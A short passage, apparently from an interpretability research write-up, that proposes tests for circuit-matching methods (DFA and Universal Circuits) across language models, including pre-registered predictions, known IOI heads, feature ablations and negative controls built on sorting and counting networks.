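To test DFA convincingly, researchers would use it to predict the circuit for a new task in another model, say from Llama to Qwen, and fix that prediction before anyone searches the target model. The prediction should beat both a general ranking of the target's components and a prediction made from the wrong task's scores. DFA would also have to find the known IOI heads in models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, where researchers can check the heads' roles.

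For Universal Circuits, researchers could test the connections between shared features. If weakening the feature for "the token before was Ada" halves the strength of a later feature for "say Lovelace" in one model, weakening its counterpart in the other model should have a similar effect. Running this test on the original models, with attention free to change, would also cover the part of the mechanism that transcoders leave out.

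Either method should also be tested on networks that use different algorithms, where it should fail to find a good match. Sun and Toneva's hand-written networks would be suitable, because some sort a list and others count its entries to reach the same answer. If a method matches a sorting network to a counting network as well as it matches one sorting network to another, it can't show whether language models from different families share an algorithm.
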